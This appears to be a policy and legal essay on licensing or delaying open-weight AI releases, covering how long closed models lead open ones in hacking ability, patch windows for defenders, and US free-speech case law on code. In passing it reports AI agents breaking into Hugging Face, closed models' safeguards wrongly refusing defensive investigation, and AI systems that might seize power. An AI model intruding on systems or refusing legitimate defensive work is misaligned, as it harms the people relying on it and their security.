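The average may also be a poor guide to an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its results don't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. If Epoch counts from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model had reached the level of the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Mythos Preview would then have kept its lead over open models for at least six months. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

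These figures apply to refusing a leading closed model, and they assume that no other closed developer offers an equivalent. An authority could ensure that only for companies within its reach. Refusing a leading *open* model might gain much less time, because its nearest competitor is another open model. Z.ai published GLM-5.1 in April 2026, and 13 days later Moonshot published the slightly higher-scoring Kimi K2.6. Even if officials had been able to block GLM-5.1, they would have delayed that level of ability by less than two weeks.

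Refusal might also lengthen the gap if foreign developers keep up partly through distillation, because they can't distil a model that nobody has released. How much this would slow them is unclear.

These lags give a rough value for *c* in the earlier formula, the share of the risk that others would create anyway. Suppose a model's risk is spread evenly over the 24 months after release, and an equivalent open model arrives after four to seven months, after which refusal prevents no further risk. A permanent refusal then prevents 17% to 29% of the risk, so *c* is between 0.71 and 0.83. For a three-month delay, *c* could be close to zero, because no open model would arrive during the delay. A short delay can therefore be more useful to an authority than a permanent refusal, as long as somebody uses the time to reduce the danger.

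### What defenders can do with four to seven months

The useful work against hacking is finding and fixing flaws before attackers have a similar model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

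But a repair protects only people who install it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users are slow to update. An attacker can also study the fix to work out what was wrong. Anthropic reports that this used to require scarce experts and that frontier models have largely removed that obstacle. In October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could identify flaws from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

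The table shows why a few extra months matter. It assumes that defenders take two months to find and fix a set of flaws, and that owners then install the fixes at a steady rate until an open model catches up.

| How fast owners install repairs (invented rates) | Still unprotected if open models catch up in 4 months | Still unprotected if they catch up in 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining systems each month | 25% | 3% |
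| One fifth of the remaining systems each month | 64% | 33% |

Browsers usually update themselves, so they would do better than either row. Hospital equipment and factory controls might do worse than both, since their owners often can't shut them down for an update. A four-month delay therefore helps a Firefox user much more than it helps someone who relies on an old hospital network.

The delay also helps far more if defenders have the model. If everyone were refused it, Mozilla would still be searching for flaws at its old speed while foreign developers caught up. Limited release to defenders, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, makes better use of the time. jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a programmer's blog post, credits both with doing a lot of good before open models had the same capability. Z.ai also let selected security partners use GLM-5.3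 before it published the weights. But even if every repair had been ready on the first day and half of the remaining systems had installed repairs each month, about 70% would still have been unprotected after its two-week delay.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar argument about AI systems that might try to seize power. If the leading closed systems were safe and about six months ahead, they could warn people and help them prepare before dangerous open ones appeared. This is reassuring only where six months is enough to prepare. Developing and distributing a vaccine against a new disease, unlike sending out a software update, would probably take longer. AISI also cautions against applying its figures for hacking to other abilities.

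### The case for publishing weights

More than 230 companies and organisations have signed the letter Microsoft published in July 2026, according to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*. They include Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also sell closed models. The signatories argue that open weights let a university or small business use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices, and that competition from open models keeps prices down. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. Low prices also benefit criminals, but there are many more ordinary users.

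Open weights also protect users from their suppliers. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own computers in June could not have lost access to it the way Fable 5's customers did. Published weights are hard to withdraw, which worries regulators but is also why some customers want them. A rule that made them easy to withdraw would therefore remove one of their main benefits.

Defenders sometimes need open-weight models as well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack. It used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. This is good evidence that defenders need models that will help them, but developers of closed models could also meet that need by giving vetted defenders versions with fewer restrictions.

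The letter's weakest argument is its comparison with open-source software, which many programmers can read and repair. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, and releasing a better version doesn't fix the copy a criminal already has. Researchers can still learn more from weights than from a hosted model, and AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, didn't sign the letter. He thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

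The two sides are closer than this suggests. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he supports mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter accepts that open weights carry real risks, but calls on policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but published weights can't be recalled, so the one effective remedy, preventing their release, is no longer available once the harm has been demonstrated.

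MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary review apparently excludes open-weight models. This is odd, because an early check matters more for open models than for hosted ones, which officials can still act against if they turn out to be dangerous after release.

Several proposals would delay dangerous open releases without banning them permanently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when to publish an advanced model, and proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment. The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish capable open versions on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluations, in return for legal permission to cooperate on security. An authority could combine these ideas by letting defenders use a new model first and allowing publication once they had fixed the flaws they found with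 it.

The authority would still have to decide whether to refuse an American model when a foreign developer had already published an equivalent one. Refusal would then prevent little harm, because users would turn to the foreign model. But the authority should check that the two are equivalent, since a developer eager to publish could base that claim on a single test.

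## Earlier attempts to license the release of code

In the 1990s the US government tried to license the publication of encryption software, which, like a model's weights, anyone could copy once it was online. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to SAN (2026), officials put strong encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. They feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide messages that American intelligence agencies wanted to read.

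### Bernstein's four pages

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. He had set it out in three forms: a paper, source code (the version of a program that people write and read) and instructions in plain English. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, recounts that the department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. It did not concede that he could publish the paper freely until after he sued.

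Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that the rules were absurd. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that nobody can practically reverse. He believed anyone could easily build an encryption system from a public hash function, and Snuffle's source code showed how in less than four printed pages. The code left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until someone added one.

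A federal district court ruled in 1996 that Bernstein's source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing rules were unconstitutional. Late that year President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but publishing encryption code online still required a licence, because foreigners could read it there. Officials judged whether each export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests." They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused could appeal within the department but not to a court. Bernstein challenged the new rules and won again in 1997.

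On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for Bernstein by two to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules gave officials "boundless discretion". In dissent, Judge Nelson called encryption code a tool for building an encryption machine. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein sometimes used it to explain ideas, but thought most people who wanted the code meant to run it.

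Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On 30 September, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the panel's opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges. SAN reports that regulators loosened the rules again before the court could rule, and that the case ended a few years later on a technicality. No appeals court ever gave a final ruling on Bernstein's claim. The Free Speech Center's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still calls the 1997 district court decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, but a district court's decision doesn't bind other judges.

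A law professor, Peter Junger, brought a similar case in Ohio. He could export his textbook on computers and the law without a licence, but not the encryption programs that went with it. Judge Krause (2026) summarises the appeal in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the licensing rules, which the government had amended by then, were justified.

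### What the controls held back

Fletcher's opinion shows how the controls hurt researchers, but it does not estimate how long the controls kept strong encryption from foreign governments, which was their purpose. Junger said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules. In 1996, software companies told the National Research Council that they were effectively at the regulators' mercy, which gave them a considerable incentive to keep their complaints private. Fletcher also thought that slowing progress in encryption harmed ordinary people, who needed it to protect their email and credit card numbers.

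The controls also had large gaps. The Commerce Department required a licence for encryption code on a floppy disk but not for the same code on paper, so a foreigner could buy a book and type the code in. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, came under criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet, but punishing him would not have recalled the copies.

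The Commerce Department made an exception to its licensing rules for most software if the same software was already available abroad, but not for encryption. Officials could therefore stop an American author from publishing encryption code that people abroad already had. An AI licensing authority could make the same mistake with open-weight models.

### When the government may license publication

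A rule that requires people to get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, and American courts strongly presume that it is unconstitutional. Fletcher gives two reasons for distrusting such licences. People may censor themselves to please the official who decides, and an official who dislikes a speaker can easily hide the real reason for a refusal.

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a city couldn't give its mayor unlimited discretion over the permits it required for newspaper racks on the street, even if it could lawfully have banned all such racks. The city's law had let the mayor refuse a permit by claiming it was "not in the public interest". A publisher can challenge such a law without first applying for a permit.

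*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, set three procedural conditions for a licence to publish. The restraint can last only for a short, specified period, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether the third condition always applies. In a later case, Justice O'Connor thought the government didn't need to go to court first when the applicants were likely to sue anyway. A large AI company could afford to sue, although Anthropic chose to negotiate over the export-control order of June 2026. A student who wanted to publish a small model might not be able to find a lawyer.

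If these rules apply to model weights, some of the proposals described earlier would fare much better than others.

| | Time limit | Access to a court | Who has to prove the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption rules, 1996 | 90 days, but none once officials referred a case to the President | None | In effect, the applicant |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | 45 days | Generally none until a final order | The Commerce Secretary, at a hearing in the department |
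| Anthropic's draft bill | No restraint until a judge orders one | From the start | The government |

New York's proposed character clause would probably be the hardest to defend, because an official who could refuse a developer for failing to "command the confidence of the community" would have about as much discretion as the mayor had in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer*.

Even with good procedure, the government needs a valid reason to refuse permission. In national security cases, Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 allows a prior restraint only if publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Hardly any refusal of a frontier model could meet this standard. A 3% chance of a $100 billion disaster may be an excellent reason to delay a model, but the disaster isn't sure to happen.

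Judges apply a less strict test to laws aimed at what code does. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), which Krause also summarises, the defendant had posted a program that decrypted DVDs, and federal law prohibited distributing such programs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech but upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a law must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The law applied because the program could decrypt DVDs, regardless of any ideas it conveyed.

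*Corley* concerned a prohibition written by Congress, with no official deciding who could publish. Banning the publication of any model that fails a specified test might therefore be legally safer than letting an official grant or refuse permission. Specifying the test would be difficult, as it is for every other part of a licence.

Short time limits on licensing decisions would weaken protection against hacking less than they seem to. If an authority had 60 days to decide and a court another 30, defenders would have about three months to fix flaws, or 43% to 75% of the four to seven months that even a permanent refusal could gain them. Moving the burden of proof to the authority would matter more, because drug law lets officials refuse when the evidence is unclear, while under *Freedman* the developer would usually win.

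### Files for printing guns

The most important recent case about code as speech concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D printing a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing the files for people in the state. The company took them offline but mailed them to customers on USB drives. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who wasn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

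New Jersey thus licensed the people who receive the files, but the publisher had no licence to apply for. This resembles proposals to give the weights of powerful models only to approved users. Since 2020 Defense Distributed has screened visitors to its website and excluded people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, so the law changed what the company does. It could do little about older copies. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the company's appeal to the Supreme Court, Blackman and Flores (2026) mention "millions of downloads" after the company published files in 2012–2013 and 2018.

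The company and a gun-rights group sued, and courts in Texas and New Jersey spent years disputing which should hear the case. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against them. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code but doesn't cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. To decide whether code is covered, judges have to look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

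This is stricter than *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause answered that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can do things that express nothing. She borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's example of robbing a bank, which is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob one but isn't protected as free speech.

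In Krause, the Third Circuit dismissed the case because the company's complaint listed many kinds of file, from printable designs to notes on gun law, without explaining what each did or which ones the state had banned. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these facts, but it declined. The Third Circuit did not rule that the gun files are unprotected or decide whether New Jersey's law was a prior restraint.

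People on opposite sides have found something to like in the ruling. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) presents it as a victory for gun control, though the title overstates the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, depending on how "expressive" judges find the code. The companies would have had more protection under *Junger*.

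Blackman and Flores want the Supreme Court to settle this disagreement. They argue that judges should first accept that code which communicates something is speech, and consider its function only when deciding whether a regulation is justified. The order matters because a publisher who fails at the first step gets no free-speech review. New Jersey initially chose not to respond to the petition, but the justices asked it to, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and by 2 December the Court hadn't decided whether to hear the case. The petition also raises the dispute over Texas and New Jersey, so the justices could take the case without settling the question about code.

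### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein's best argument doesn't work well for model weights. Fletcher protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and she expressed no opinion on the object code that a computer runs. Weights are further from ordinary writing than either, because a training process produces them and nobody can learn much by reading them.

Krause's comparison with navigation charts also counts against protecting weights. Courts have treated charts as technical products, even though they contain information, because users simply rely on them. Most people who download a model use it in much the same way. According to SAN, Rozenshtein sees no reason to treat the distribution of weights as automatically protected, unlike academic research and readable source code.

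The best reply is that a file can carry speech even if people can't read it. Nobody can read the data in a music recording, but a government that banned the recording would plainly be restricting music. A model's weights similarly produce text that people read, and developers train models to express some values and avoid others. Groups supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon made the related argument that forcing Claude to express ideas Anthropic rejects would be compelled speech. But unlike a recording, which contains a performance somebody chose, a model can produce billions of answers that nobody has chosen or seen. The argument is also much stronger when an official dislikes a model's political opinions than when an official has found that the model can break into a hospital's computers.

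Researchers can also use weights to share information. If a university group publishes a small model so that others can study how it stores facts, the group is using the weights to support a scientific claim, and that use could well qualify as speech under Krause's test. A company that publishes a model for businesses to run would have a weaker case. The same kind of file could therefore get different treatment depending on who publishes it and why, which is reasonable but hard to administer.

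Developers could borrow another argument from Defense Distributed's lawyers, who say its files "do not self-execute" and are "mere information stores" because a person still needs a printer, materials and judgment to make a gun. Model weights don't run themselves either. But neither does a computer virus on a disk, and Krause points out that laws against spreading viruses don't automatically violate free speech.

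Most published weights would therefore probably fail the Third Circuit's test, though no court has ruled on the question. *Junger* gives code more protection, but it concerned source code and may not protect weights. The Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no binding *Bernstein* opinion to follow. The customer that sued over the June 2026 order made no First Amendment claim, according to SAN, so that case wouldn't have settled the question either.

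A legislator who isn't sure could explicitly protect papers and source code and require permission only for the weights of the most capable models. That distinction makes more sense for AI than it did for encryption. Anyone could turn four printed pages into a working part of an encryption program, but a reader who knows exactly how a company trained a frontier model still needs an enormous amount of computing power to reproduce it.

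### Running a service and publishing a file

Besides publishing, a company that hosts a model runs computers, takes payments and carries out tasks for customers, and governments routinely regulate businesses that do these things. Fletcher's opinion gives the example of a building permit system, which a city could abuse to stop a hostile newspaper from building a printing plant. Because the system isn't aimed at expression, a newspaper normally has to wait for actual abuse before it sues. A safety licence for hosted models would be more like a building permit than like the encryption rules.

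On the other hand, a hosted model's answers are words that people read, so they look more like speech than the weights do. A licence condition requiring the provider to block working attack code would be easier to defend than one requiring it to block criticism of the government. If officials reviewed answers by subject or opinion, the licence would begin to look like censorship, even though it regulated a business.

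A rule against publishing weights would forbid someone to post a file for the public to read, copy and study. The file may be functional, but posting it is closer to what Bernstein wanted to do than offering a hosted service is. A licensing rule therefore probably faces more legal risk when it covers published weights than when it covers hosted services, although refusing permission before release also matters more for weights.

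### Barring a publisher for past conduct

If weights are speech, an authority could hardly ever use a developer's record to stop it from publishing them. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a state court had shut down a newspaper as a public nuisance because of scandalous articles in earlier issues. The Supreme Court struck down the order, holding that the state could punish the publisher for a libel he had already printed but couldn't use his past articles to forbid future ones.

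A developer that had lied to regulators about one model could similarly be heavily fined or prosecuted and still be free to publish the next model. This would remove one of the main benefits of a conduct ground, because a fine comes too late if the next model is dangerous. An authority could still use the developer's record to decide how closely to check its tests and security. It could probably also refuse the developer a licence to run a hosted service, as long as the misconduct concerned safety and the rule applied equally to everyone.

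If weights are purely functional, the grounds in drug and airline law for refusing applicants over their conduct are a much better guide, and barring a dishonest developer from publishing could be lawful. Even then, officials couldn't treat a company's criticism of the government as misconduct. Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon depended on that kind of retaliation, and she didn't need to decide whether a model's weights are speech.

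### Outside the United States

The First Amendment limits only American governments, so a licensing law in Britain or the European Union wouldn't have to satisfy *Freedman* or *Lakewood*, and nobody could use *Bernstein* to strike it down. The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, including for national security and public safety. It also expressly permits countries to license broadcasters and cinemas. A European government would still have to show that refusing to license a model was proportionate, but it would have more room to put the burden of proof on the developer.

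The American rule can still affect other countries. Fletcher rejected the argument that an export control is exempt from the First Amendment just because it concerns foreign readers, since the control restricted Bernstein's own right to speak. If American courts gave weights similar protection, a European authority could refuse to license a model and fine companies that used it, but Europeans could still download the weights from an American website that the US government had no power to close.
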